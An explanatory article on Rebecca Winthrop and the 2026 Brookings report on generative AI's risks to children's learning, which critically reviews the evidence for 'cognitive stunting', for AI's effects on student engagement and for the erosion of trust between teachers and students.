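# Rebecca Winthrop on generative AI in education and its risks to learners

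## Winthrop, the Brookings study and its verdict on AI in schools

Rebecca Winthrop, an education researcher, directs the Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She led its Global Task Force on AI in Education, a group of education leaders and AI specialists who studied how generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other content on request) affects children's learning. In the resulting study, published in January 2026, she and four co-authors concluded that, for now, the risks of using generative AI in children's education outweigh the benefits, largely because the way many children use it damages their capacity to learn.

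Winthrop came to AI from work on school systems and student motivation. She has a doctorate from Columbia University's Teachers College and is an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, according to the biography in *Best Practices for Building AI Awareness in Young Learners*, an AI for Education webinar where she presented the findings. With Eileen McGivney she wrote *Why Wait 100 Years?* (2015), a Brookings report on the global gap in education. With Jenny Anderson she wrote *The Disengaged Teen*, a book on how teenagers engage or fail to engage with school. ChatGPT came out when they were halfway through the book.

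### How children reach AI

Winthrop (2026), in *How to Rein in the Bad of AI*, cites a survey by the College Board, which runs the SAT, in which 84% of US high school students said they use AI for schoolwork. Vilcarino (2026), in *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School*, reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, found that 86% of students and 85% of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year.

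Use is high in other countries too. *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, by Burns, Winthrop and colleagues, collects surveys from six of them. In South Korea, 95% of 13- to 19-year-olds had used ChatGPT by 2024, as had 58% of 9- to 17-year-olds in Argentina. In Singapore, 80% of teenagers used generative AI at least once a week. The surveys used different questions and covered different age groups, so they can't be used to rank countries, and some don't distinguish a student who tried ChatGPT once from one who uses it every night. They do show that the children Winthrop worries about are the majority.

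Most of this use takes place where teachers cannot see it. Many chatbots accept users from the age of 13, and younger children can enter a false birth date. Snapchat has a built-in AI friend, My AI, and Meta has added a chatbot to its apps. One US high school student told Winthrop's team that their school's ban on ChatGPT hardly mattered because students photographed their homework and asked the chatbots in their social media apps to do it. A member of the task force's steering committee said, "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are." Winthrop also points out that ChatGPT use fell steeply in the summer of 2025, when classes were out. The drop is consistent with heavy homework use, but universities were on holiday too, so it can't be attributed to schoolchildren alone.

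Students' use of AI is more controlled in school. Some use general chatbots on school laptops, often without permission, but Winthrop thinks students there more often use AI built around a particular lesson. A digital textbook may include a chatbot that explains a confusing paragraph another way. In Singapore, an educational AI gives students feedback on punctuation and grammar while their teachers comment on argument and style.

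### Why a premortem

The task force began work in September 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. It chose to run a premortem, a study of how something could go wrong, done before it has. The task force wanted to do this before classroom habits had set. The Brookings Institution's *Brookings Global Task Force on AI in Education* page explains that a team imagines itself in a future year, such as 2035, and assumes that "our innovation, product, or project has failed." Its members brainstorm causes, discuss how each might have come about and sort them into categories. Then they work backward to the present, pick out the most critical risks and decide what to do about them now.

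Social media was the reason for the hurry. "We've seen this movie before," Winthrop said in the AI for Education webinar, where she argued that people who understood child development had no seat at the table while companies shaped those platforms. Punya Mishra, an education scholar who served on the task force, remembers it a little differently. In *An AI Premortem*, Mishra (2026) writes that educators were paying attention, but he and others were so busy working out how to use social media in class that they gave little thought to what it might do to society. Winthrop's account suggests giving experts in child development a say in design, while the remedy implied by Mishra's is a habit of asking what could go wrong, as people do in a premortem.

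Neither account is evidence that AI will do harm. The nearest thing to evidence in this part of the case concerns mobile internet. The Brookings Institution's *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes en un mundo* (2026), a Spanish-language summary of the report, cites a study by Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper of 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries. The spread of 3G coverage between 2000 and 2018 was associated with statistically significant falls in their maths, reading and science scores, and in their social relationships and sense of belonging at school. This is a good reason not to assume that more technology means more learning, but it has no bearing on whether a chatbot that explains fractions helps or hurts.

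### What the team did

Mary Burns, Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the report. It covers only generative AI and people under 18, and draws on 505 participants in 50 countries, a review of more than 400 articles and studies, and a Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions in rounds and revise their judgments after seeing what the group thinks. The panel's 21 education leaders and AI specialists met between June and August 2025.

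Burns and colleagues report interviewing 226 people, holding focus groups with 71 experts and consulting 232 stakeholders. Those figures add up to 529, so presumably some people took part in more than one way. When Winthrop later said the team "interviewed more than 500" people, she was combining the three groups.

The Brookings study charted the risks raised by 298 of its participants: 117 teachers, 72 experts, 68 students and 41 parents. The blogger fitzyhistory (2026) gives the percentages in *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*. Harm to thinking and learning accounted for 65% among students, 46% among parents and 44% among teachers, but only 18% among experts. Safety accounted for 27% among experts, but only 6% among teachers and 3% among parents.

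The student figure stands out because it is hard to dismiss as adults complaining about the young. Still, 68 students in a study that spans 50 countries cannot represent schoolchildren in general, and the share of people who worry about damage doesn't show how much has occurred. The experts' 18% also deserves more notice than it has had. The experts presumably knew the research best, yet they were the least inclined to put cognitive harm first, perhaps because they had more dangers in mind.

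The same caution applies to any tally of how often participants mentioned harms and benefits. Such a tally can show what was on people's minds, but not whether the harms outweigh the benefits, because a trivial harm and a life-changing benefit each count once. The team's first research question was about risks, which also skews the count toward harms.

### The benefits and the risks

Burns and colleagues list six benefits: wider access to education, time saved for teachers, better learning outcomes, personalized teaching, accessibility for students with disabilities, and improved assessment. In Afghanistan, where the Taliban has shut girls out of education beyond primary school, one program uses AI to turn the Afghan curriculum into short lessons that it sends over WhatsApp in Dari, Pashto and English. Children with aphasia, a condition that impairs speech, have used synthetic copies of their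 own voices to talk in class. Teachers told the researchers that AI can adjust the difficulty of a passage to the reader, which helps students learning a second language.

GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) mentions a US study in which teachers who use AI estimated that it saved them nearly six hours a week, or about six weeks over a school year. Students benefit only if teachers spend the saved time on them.

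There are also six risks. The first is to cognitive development. Students hand their thinking to the tool, and Winthrop fears that skills they never practice will never fully form, which she calls cognitive stunting. The second is social and emotional. AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, tend to agree with the user. Winthrop's example is a child who complains about washing the dishes. The chatbot sympathizes, whereas a friend would say that everybody has to do it. She argues that a child used to the chatbot will find it harder to take correction, which is a large part of learning.

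The others are loss of trust between students and teachers, threats to safety and privacy, dependence, and inequality. Winthrop argues that because the more advanced AI models are more accurate and cost more, schools must pay extra for correct information, for what she calls the first time in the history of educational technology. Bias can be a less visible problem. In the AI for Education webinar, Winthrop described a test in which Mishra and his colleagues gave ChatGPT the same student essay twice and asked for feedback, changing only whether the student liked rap or classical music. The feedback for the classical fan was a full grade level more sophisticated.

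### Why the risks count for more

Two lists of six do not add up to a verdict. The authors get there by claiming that the items on one list are of a different kind from those on the other. In the words of the Brookings Institution's *A new direction for students in an AI world*, the risks "undermine children's foundational development" and may keep the benefits from being realized. Set out as steps, the argument runs like this:

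1. The benefits of AI in education depend on a child's capacity to learn, which includes the ability to work with teachers and classmates.
2. Generative AI, as children now use it, damages that capacity.
3. So the risks do harm directly and also shrink the benefits, and they count for more even where the benefits are real.

In one example from the Brookings study, if students stop trusting their teachers, they benefit less from better AI-made teaching materials, because students learn from materials through a teacher they believe. The example rests on what education researchers call the instructional core, the interaction between student, teacher and content, to which the study adds parents. According to the study, AI enriches learning when it strengthens these four or brings them together, and diminishes learning when it weakens them or keeps them apart.

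The first step of the argument is stronger for some benefits than for others. A personal tutor is of little use to a child who has lost the patience to be taught. But a synthetic voice helps a child with aphasia whatever else is happening in the class, and an Afghan girl at home may have no lessons other than those on WhatsApp. The study partly accounts for this by tying the dangers of overreliance to communities that already have regular access to AI.

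The second step matters more. Damage to a foundation outweighs an improvement built on it only if the damage is serious and reaches enough children. A class that becomes slightly less willing to read hard texts, but gains a lot of practice it would not otherwise have had, could be better off overall. The harm and the benefit may also fall on different children. The Brookings study traces the benefits mostly to narrow, purpose-built uses of AI and the risks to open-ended use of chatbots, so a school could have many of the benefits without many of the risks, or the reverse. The study's verdict therefore applies to the whole rollout on its current course, as Winthrop indicates when she says the risks overshadow the benefits "if we do nothing different."

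The Brookings study also uses both "foundational" and "fixable," which are in some tension. The two words are compatible if "fixable" means that society can still change course, but if it means that a child who has missed years of practice can readily make them up, the damage is less foundational than the argument requires.

### Penuel's objection

William Penuel, who studies learning at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed the report for the National Education Policy Center, a research center at the university that commissions outside reviews of think tank publications. He valued the report's breadth and thought it useful for anticipating harms and benefits. His main complaint about the evidence is that Winthrop and her coauthors do not systematically weigh it by quality or type (Penuel, 2026, *NEPC Review*). He believes this leaves readers free to draw divergent conclusions (National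 Education Policy Center, *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI*, 2026). He also faults them for being reluctant to judge decisively whether future benefits could outweigh today's risks.

One teacher told the researchers, "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems" (Fortune, 2026). The teacher may well be right about those students, but a remark like that, a survey of opinions, a consensus among 21 panelists and a controlled experiment support a claim about damage to very different degrees. Readers need to know which kind of evidence supports each risk. Having more than 400 studies does not settle this, because weak studies can all lean the same way as a result of the same flaw.

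The best reply to Penuel is that a premortem looks for possible harms in advance and can't be expected to document them as a postmortem would. Winthrop and her colleagues concede that rigorous long-term research on AI and students is scarce, and they offer their findings as a first view of where things are heading. ProFuturo's *Learning in the Age of Cognitive Delegation* likewise describes the approach as preventive, a search for plausible risks before the effects become entrenched. Studies that follow children from their first chatbot to adulthood will take more than a decade, and by then those children will have finished school. Waiting for proof would expose a whole cohort to the harm if it is real, whereas schools that were careful would lose some convenience and some useful tools if it turned out to be small.

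That is a good case for publishing early and acting on incomplete evidence, but it gives less support to the verdict that risks overshadow benefits at this moment. The verdict compares present risks with present benefits, and an exercise that begins by assuming failure is designed to find only the risks. Caution can also harm students, as when a school withholds the tool that lets a dyslexic student read the textbook. Grading the evidence would not have delayed the report. The studies were already available, and the Brookings team could have marked which risks rest on experiments and which on testimony. Its method practically required this, since picking out the most critical risks takes some way of telling a well-supported risk from a guess.

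## Cognitive stunting and the evidence for it

The risk to children's thinking supports the verdict more than the other five risks do. In a May 2026 Brookings essay, *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?*, Winthrop argues for renaming this risk "cognitive stunting" because she is worried about skills that never fully develop.

The task force's report had instead used the terms "cognitive offloading" and "cognitive decline". It described a loop in which students hand tasks to AI, get better grades and save time, come to depend on the tool and hand over even more, with cognitive decline as the result. Winthrop and her co-authors chose the two terms after some debate because the people they interviewed talked that way, but she now thinks neither fits a child.

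### Offloading, decline and stunting

Cognitive offloading means using a tool or a physical action to reduce mental work. New Scientist gives the example of writing a shopping list instead of memorizing it. Winthrop does not object to this and notes that people have done it with every tool since the wheel. But people can only offload a skill they already have. The word "decline," usually applied to old age, likewise implies losing an ability a person once had.

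Suppose a 45-year-old town planner and a 13-year-old student each ask a chatbot for an essay arguing that their town should close its main street to cars, and they get equally good essays. The planner has written such arguments for twenty years. She notices that her essay doesn't mention delivery trucks, and if the chatbot were down she would write the essay herself, more slowly, so she is offloading the work. If she never wrote another argument, her skill would weaken, which would be decline.

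The student's teacher wanted her to find evidence, notice that some of it favors the other side, and settle on a position she could defend. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, Winthrop calls these "hugely difficult skills to develop" and says they come through practice. The student has practiced none of them, and she can't tell whether the essay is any good. Several years of such essays might do harm, though one does not. Winthrop herself is in the planner's position. According to a note on her May essay, an AI tool searched for sources and did light copyediting.

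The distinction between offloading and stunting depends more on whether a person already has the skill than on their age. Some students told Winthrop that they use AI only for busywork on material they already know, which is offloading. But an adult who takes up programming with a chatbot may never learn to program. Children are more at risk of stunting because they still have many skills to learn.

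Stunting is also harder to see than decline, because a stunted child may still improve every year, only by less than she would have without AI. Showing that stunting has happened therefore requires some idea of how the same children would otherwise have developed.

### The argument and the calculator

Few teachers would dispute Winthrop's premise that children learn to think by making an effort and getting things wrong. She argues that wide AI use, meaning open-ended use of general chatbots not designed for learning, takes the effort out of tasks children would have practiced on. If nothing else makes up for the lost practice, the skills don't develop.

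A child who lets a chatbot write her history essay may still argue with her sister, work out the rules of a complicated game and defend an opinion in class. Winthrop gives little evidence on whether these activities make up for the writing she skips. Her best support comes in an interview with Allison, in *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back*, where she describes writing as a highly effective way to teach critical thinking at scale. This is plausible, since little else in a teenager's week requires an hour of assembling evidence.

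It is also unclear whether children must practice reasoning by a certain age. Someone who skipped the practice at 13 might get it at 19. Physical stunting can have effects that last into adulthood, and Winthrop's comparison suggests that cognitive stunting might too, but she offers no evidence of a similar window for learning to reason. Students may not correct the problem unprompted. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' cognitive habits, found that responsible use of AI did not automatically come with academic seniority or more experience with the tools.

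Winthrop rejects the common argument that these worries repeat math teachers' old objections to calculators, a comparison she says makes her "head explode." Calculators took over arithmetic, which is a small part of mathematics, and couldn't do English homework. Teachers also kept teaching arithmetic before they let students use calculators. A chatbot can do almost any assignment, so a student who uses it for everything may not have to think in any subject.

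This is a good answer on how much could go wrong, but it doesn't establish that anything has. Winthrop also grants that calculators probably left children with weaker arithmetic. Most people accepted that loss, just as she says she has "blissfully" given her spatial reasoning over to Google Maps. The calculator example therefore suggests that some skills are worth giving up, not that tools leave skills intact, and hardly anyone would include reasoning among those skills. It also suggests a remedy of teaching the skill before introducing the tool.

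### The two studies in her essay

Winthrop's essay describes two studies. The larger is almost certainly Gerlich (2025), published in *AI Tools in Society*. Gerlich, of SBS Swiss Business School, surveyed 666 people about their use of AI tools, offloading habits and critical thinking. According to Writing Partners, the participants lived in the United Kingdom and were in three age groups (17–25, 26–45, and 46 and older). PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025) adds that the measures of critical thinking included self-assessment and performance tests, and that Gerlich interviewed 50 participants.

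In Gerlich's survey, people who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores, and a statistical analysis linked the two through cognitive offloading. The youngest group depended most on AI and scored lowest. But Gerlich measured people only once, so the survey cannot show which came first. People may turn to AI because they already find analysis hard. His definition of AI tools also includes virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, which differ greatly from a chatbot that writes essays.

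Age is a problem too, because 20-year-olds have had less education than 50-year-olds, and education mattered a great deal in Gerlich's data. In September 2025 Gerlich published a *Correction* replacing a table that had accidentally duplicated another, and stated that his conclusions stood. By the new table's figures, education level accounts for about 86% of the variation in deep thinking activities and age for about 7%. The education figure is surprisingly high for a survey of this kind, and it leaves little variation for anything else, including AI, to explain.

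Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) ran the other study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, at the MIT Media Lab. They recruited 54 adults aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston and gave them 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from the SAT. A third could use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a third could use a search engine without AI answers, and the rest had no tools. Each person came for three sessions over four months and wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which records electrical activity in the brain.

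The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different points on the scalp influence each other. They also remembered less. After the first session, none of the 18 could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, while only three in the search group and two in the no-tools group failed. Teachers similarly tell Winthrop that students can't remember work they turned in shortly before. But most of the gap closed once participants knew the question was coming. In the second session, four of the ChatGPT group failed, compared with two in each of the other groups. In the third, six failed, again compared with two in each of the others.

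Eighteen people came back for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and they showed lower brain connectivity than the no-tools group had reached by its later sessions. Those who had written unaided now used ChatGPT, and they showed stronger connectivity than the regular ChatGPT users had. Kosmyna and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt" for putting off mental effort now and facing the consequences later. They conclude that students should try on their own before using AI, which is close to Winthrop's view.

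Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticize the study in *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculating that a design like this needed about 159 participants. They point out that weaker connectivity may reflect lower motivation or a different strategy, and that the search group quoted as well as people who had no tool, even though it also relied on one. They also found that Kosmyna and colleagues contradict themselves about the fourth session, reporting in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted better than the other group and in another that they quoted worse. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues see no strong evidence that using the chatbot harmed performance itself.

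Winthrop also reads more into the study than it contains. She writes that the ChatGPT essays were of lower quality and reflected "diminished critical inquiry," among other faults. That phrase comes from a list of the long-term harms Kosmyna and colleagues expect from cognitive debt, not from their assessment of the essays. Two English teachers graded the essays without knowing which tools each writer had used. They found many of the obviously AI-written ones "soulless" and gave them lower marks for content and uniqueness, but higher marks for language, structure and accuracy.

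The larger difficulty is that, by Winthrop's own definition, students at MIT and Harvard who let ChatGPT write their essays are offloading, because they learned to write essays years ago. Neither study could have observed a child failing to develop a skill, since Gerlich's survey included nobody under 17 and the MIT experiment included nobody under 18.

### An experiment with high school students

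The best evidence that AI can cause a loss of learning at school age comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The researchers ran a randomized experiment in Turkey with nearly a thousand high school students in three grades. During math practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot, GPT Base, another used GPT Tutor, whose guardrails steered it toward hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model.

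Students with GPT Base did 48% better on the practice problems than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. Then everyone took an exam without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students who had practiced with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. GPT Tutor's guardrails largely removed the loss. Bastani and colleagues think students had used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch."

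Because the tools were assigned at random, weaker students' preference for chatbots can't explain the difference. The participants were also the right age. But they lost some of the mathematics they had just been practicing, which a student can review later. The experiment doesn't show that they became worse at learning mathematics, let alone at thinking.

Current models make far fewer mistakes in school math than GPT-4 did, so they will mislead fewer students, but they also give students less reason to check the answers. The loss today could be larger or smaller than 17%.

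A study of 3.2 million exchanges with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years, summarized in *PAUSE* (2026), comes closer to showing a lasting effect. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can readily do, and this did lasting harm to their performance on later supervised questions. But this is evidence that students remembered less of a course, not that they never learned to reason.

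Winthrop's claims vary in strength. In the May essay, she mostly asks what would follow if stunting were happening, and how anyone would know. In the interview with Allison, she says that cognitive stunting, along with weaker relationships and lower trust, is "already in full swing." The evidence supports the essay's more tentative claim. It gives reason to fear stunting, particularly in students who use AI on most of their work, but no study has yet observed it.

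### Creative thinking

In a 2026 *New York Times* essay, which DT Next reprinted, Winthrop extends her argument to creative thinking, the ability to come up with original and useful ideas. She argues that brainstorming is the work, in response to students and teachers who often tell her it's fine to brainstorm with a chatbot as long as the student does the "real work" of writing. Once a chatbot suggests a direction, people tend to settle on it, and they can't easily tell later which ideas were theirs.

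Her main evidence comes from Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University. Green is a co-author of *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues), which compares the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The paper measures variety at several levels, from single words to whole essays. After the release, applicants used a wider range of words, but their sentences and essays became more alike in meaning. This trend was widespread and strongest among minority applicants. Readers still judged the newer essays more creative because the vocabulary impressed them.

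Winthrop also cites a finding that human essays offered up to eight times more new ideas than AI ones. This probably comes from *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, by Moon, Green and Kushlev, which analyzed 2,200 admissions essays and measured how much each additional essay added to the pool of ideas. The study compares people's writing with ChatGPT's, so the figure doesn't apply to a student who asks a chatbot for a few suggestions.

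In another experiment she mentions, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser compared short stories that people wrote with and without AI help. Readers enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more, but the plots were more alike. Each writer may have gained, but the sameness is a loss to a class or a culture. This loss is different from stunting, which happens to a person, because students who hand in nearly identical stories could still be able to invent good ones alone.

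In *Organizations are misdiagnosing what's killing their innovation* (2026), Bryce Engelland of the Thomson Reuters Institute objects that Winthrop chose the worst possible genre, the application essay. He argues that long before ChatGPT, applicants had learned a formula in which they presented themselves as damaged, but not too damaged, and recovered by the last paragraph. His parents sold his mother's pinball machine to afford the $2,000 consultant who taught him the formula. He thinks a free chatbot gives poorer applicants the polish that richer ones used to buy.

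He is probably right about the genre, but that weakens Green's result less than he suggests, because a before-and-after comparison doesn't need original essays as its starting point. If the essays were formulaic in 2021 and more so in 2024, something still changed, and essays that were already alike had less room to converge. His reading in terms of fairness is also incomplete. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a study of essays submitted to one selective university between 2020 and 2024, warns that AI may even out access to writing help while creating new gaps in how much that help contributes to success.

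A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. One such change came in 2023, when some colleges rewrote their essay questions after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions. Fortune (2023) reported that the previous year's prompts had asked about topics like books and summers, while new ones asked about applicants' own experiences. New questions could make essays more alike even without AI. They might also matter most to minority applicants, the group in which Green's team found the strongest trend.

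Green and his colleagues address this with three controlled experiments, which included some participants from the same pool of applicants. AI use produced the same pattern of richer words and narrower ideas. Engelland accepts that these experiments suggest a real effect of AI. So AI probably makes essays more alike, though the admissions data alone can't show how much of the change since 2022 it caused. The essays also don't show whether the applicants have fewer ideas when they work without AI. Winthrop told Allison she doesn't know whether anyone could design a brainstorming tool that supports divergent thinking.

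### Measuring stunting

Winthrop proposes measuring cognitive stunting, which nobody has yet done. American pediatricians have checked children's height and weight against norms for their age since 1977. A low figure gives the doctor a reason to look further but is not a diagnosis. She wants Congress to hold hearings or commission studies on whether a similar check could work for thinking, beginning with an agreed definition.

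Winthrop names two existing efforts that might help. The NIH Toolbox, from the US National Institutes of Health, is a set of tests with norms for each age from 7 to over 85, and companion sets cover ages 3 to 6. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study follows more than 10,000 young people and aims to establish standards for normal brain development. She asks whether either would detect the effects of less effortful thinking, and both might miss them. A child could do well on short tests of memory and attention and still be unable to weigh two conflicting sources. The ABCD Study recruited its participants at age 9 or 10, between 2016 and 2018, so they were teenagers when ChatGPT came out. Their data are a useful record of growing up mostly without it, but researchers would need younger children for comparison.

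If most children use AI heavily and develop a little less, a child who falls short will look average next to her classmates. Any chart would therefore need norms from before 2022, but the children used to set them lived through school closures during the pandemic.

A good chart could show that something is wrong and in which children, but it would not identify the cause. Physical stunting can come from poor nutrition, infection or neglect, and Winthrop acknowledges that social media, too little sleep and lack of exercise could all affect children's thinking. Comparing teenagers who use AI with those who don't is also difficult, because few now avoid it altogether, and those who do probably differ from their classmates in other ways, such as how much they enjoy schoolwork. To find out whether AI is responsible, researchers would need an experiment like the Turkish one, but lasting several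 school years instead of a few lessons and ending with tests on problems the students had never practiced.

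## Student engagement, trust and the temptation to let AI do the work

The more of their work students hand over to AI, the more practice they lose. Winthrop thinks how much they hand over depends largely on how they approach school. She began studying student engagement during the pandemic, when she realized she had been wrong about which of her two sons was engaged at school.

### The four modes

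In *The Disengaged Teen*, Anderson and Winthrop (2025) describe four ways students approach learning. In resister mode, students avoid or disrupt it, for instance by skipping class or playing sick. In passenger mode, they coast, doing as little as they can get away with. In achiever mode, they work hard for top grades and may come to measure their worth by them. In explorer mode, they are driven by curiosity, have a say in the work and persist through setbacks.

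The modes differ in engagement and agency. Engagement is what students do with their motivation, such as paying attention or finishing a task. Agency is the initiative they take to shape their learning. Explorers have both, and passengers have little of either. Achievers are engaged but mostly follow instructions. Resisters take initiative but direct it against school. In Talking to Teens' *From Passenger to Explorer Mode*, Winthrop gives the example of an explorer who asks to write her essay on Mars when the class is studying the solar system.

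Anderson and Winthrop warn against treating the modes as identities, because a student can be a passenger in math and an explorer in photography. They developed the modes from research on motivation and from interviews and focus groups with teachers, parents and almost 100 students. They wanted language that parents could use. The modes are better understood as useful descriptions than as types found through statistical analysis.

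### What the survey measured

The figures come from *The Disengagement Gap* (Winthrop, Shoukry and Nitkin, 2025), which analyzed 66,662 responses to a survey by Transcend, an education nonprofit. US students in grades 3 to 12 answered between October 2021 and March 2024, and the researchers weighted the responses to match the national school population. The 30 questions covered students' experience of school, with items such as "I can be myself in school" and "At school I get to develop my own ideas." The researchers averaged each student's answers on a five-point scale and used the result to assign a mode.

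| Mode | Average answer | Grades 3–5 | Grades 6–8 | Grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resister | 1–2.5 | 4% | 13% | 16% |
| Passenger | 2.6–3.5 | 29% | 49% | 50% |
| Achiever | 3.6–4.4 | 53% | 34% | 30% |
| Explorer | 4.5 or more | 14% | 4% | 4% |

The survey measures experiences that probably influence engagement, and Winthrop and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure engagement directly. In her Senate testimony, *The State of K-12 Education* (2025), Winthrop was careful to say that under 4% of middle and high school students say they have experiences that help them regularly explore in school. In interviews, she shortens this to students who say they are regularly in explorer mode. Allison mistakenly turned the figure into 4% of students' time, which the survey didn't measure.

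A bigger problem with the scoring is that it reduces modes with two dimensions to a single average. Resisters are supposed to have agency, yet the survey puts students in resister mode if they disagreed with most statements, including the one about having a say in what happens to them. The cutoff for explorers is also so high that a student who answered "agree" to everything would average 4 and count as an achiever. The 4% figure therefore shows that few older students are very positive about school, but it doesn't show how many take initiative.

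The same goes for passengers. In *How to Help Your Disengaged Teen Succeed*, Anderson and Winthrop write that half of kids are coasting and doing the bare minimum. But the survey found that about half of older students gave lukewarm answers about school. Some of those students may work quite hard.

The decline with age holds regardless of the scoring. 74% of third graders said they loved school, compared with 26% of tenth graders, and the share who said they were learning a lot fell from 86% to 44%. Parents noticed much less of the decline. Among parents of tenth graders, 65% thought their children loved school.

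### Who lets AI do the work

Winthrop's account implies that students' modes should predict how they use AI. Passengers want to finish assignments as quickly as possible, and a chatbot lets them. Achievers want to protect their grades, so they may use AI when honest work looks risky. Explorers have the least reason to skip the work because it interests them. She says less about resisters, who may not hand in homework at all. These predictions are sensible, but the survey can't test them because none of its questions mentioned AI.

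Winthrop is impatient with "study modes," chatbot settings that guide a student through a problem instead of just answering it. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, she compares study mode to broccoli and doubts that students will choose it when the ordinary chatbot will give them the answers. She suspects technology companies design for motivated students because their designers were motivated students themselves.

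The success of guardrails in the Turkish experiment doesn't answer her objection, because the researchers chose which chatbot each group used. At home, a student can leave study mode whenever it becomes tiresome. Study modes could still help students who want to learn, or classes where the teacher controls which tool is open, but they do little for students who only want to finish their work.

Motivation may not be enough to keep students from letting AI do their work. Winthrop describes an Ivy League freshman who was getting a C in a difficult class and said her classmates were using AI and getting As. The student was proud of the C because she was learning the material, but she wanted to go to graduate school and wasn't sure how much longer she could keep being honest.

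The student can't know how many of her classmates used AI, but the pressure on her is real even if she is wrong about some of them. Graduate schools compare applicants, so other people's As make her C worth less. Her problem is competition rather than disengagement, so more curiosity wouldn't solve it. Grades would have to depend on work that AI couldn't do for her classmates.

Other students' AI use can also make honest work harder. Winthrop told Allison about a high school student who didn't use AI but whose classmates did. Their homework looked good, so the teacher thought the class had understood the material and moved on quickly. The student fell further behind and felt she had to use AI to catch up.

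### Does AI make students passengers?

Brookings' *How to tell if your kids are excited about learning*, a tip sheet for parents, claims that overusing AI "can push kids into Passenger mode." The reasoning is that children who let AI write and solve problems for them miss the satisfaction of working things out, and gradually lose curiosity and persistence. Burns and colleagues also list "expanding passenger mode" among the cognitive risks.

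Some students have told Winthrop that they can no longer start their homework without AI, which fits the claim. But the only study the tip sheet cites is the engagement survey. In objecting to study mode, Winthrop assumes the reverse, that students who are already coasting turn to AI. Both could be true, in which case bored students would turn to AI and become more bored by using it.

AI can't be the original cause of the decline in enthusiasm. Winthrop and colleagues mention that Lee Jenkins, an education consultant, asked 3,000 teachers what share of their students loved school. His results, published in 2021, before ChatGPT, showed nearly the same decline from grade to grade.

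AI can also discourage students who hardly use it. Winthrop often hears students ask why they should do a task that AI does better and faster. Students would still have reason to ask this if their chatbots were taken away.

To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same students about their AI use and engagement every few months and see which changes first. This would be better than a single survey, though a dull teacher or a bout of depression could still affect both. An experiment would be more convincing. Johnmarshall Reeve, who studies motivation, has worked with colleagues on 35 randomized trials in 18 countries in which teachers learned to give students more say in their lessons. If a new trial also recorded AI use, and the trained teachers' students let AI do less of their work, that would show disengagement is part of the cause. To test whether AI use reduces engagement,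 schools could randomly assign some classes to use AI for homework help for a term and others to go without it, then compare students' interest in the subject.

Why students turn to AI affects what schools should do first. If students use it because they are bored, blocking chatbots will leave them bored, and they will probably find another shortcut.

### Trust between teachers and students

Winthrop says the loss of trust between students and teachers worries her more than any other risk in the task force's study. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, she says that 50% of teachers don't trust that students' work is their own, and that 50% of students don't trust their teachers, whom they suspect of secretly using AI to plan lessons and grade. In an interview with Education Week (2026), she describes the same mutual distrust more cautiously, without the percentages.

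The teacher figure comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited in Brookings' *When teachers lose trust in student work* (2026). *Up in the Air* (Dwyer and Laird, 2024) reported on a November and December 2023 survey of 460 US public school teachers of grades 6 to 12. In it, 52% agreed that generative AI had made them "more distrustful" of whether students' work was really theirs. A teacher can be more distrustful than before and still believe that most of her students are honest. Distrust had also fallen since the previous school year.

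The student figure probably comes from the same organization's 2025 survey, the basis of *Hand in Hand* by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools* reports that half of students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. If this is the source, Winthrop has changed its meaning, because a student might feel less connected after spending the lesson looking at a screen, without suspecting her teacher of anything.

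The task force's interviews are better evidence that students have their own doubts, though they can't show how common those doubts are. Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education* reports that students trusted teachers less when the teachers used AI for lesson plans and assignments without being open about it. Openness may not always be enough. Winthrop says that when teachers offer AI feedback on drafts they wouldn't have time to comment on themselves, students take it as a sign that the teacher doesn't care. In the same interviews, 16% of teachers called the erosion of trust a significant concern.

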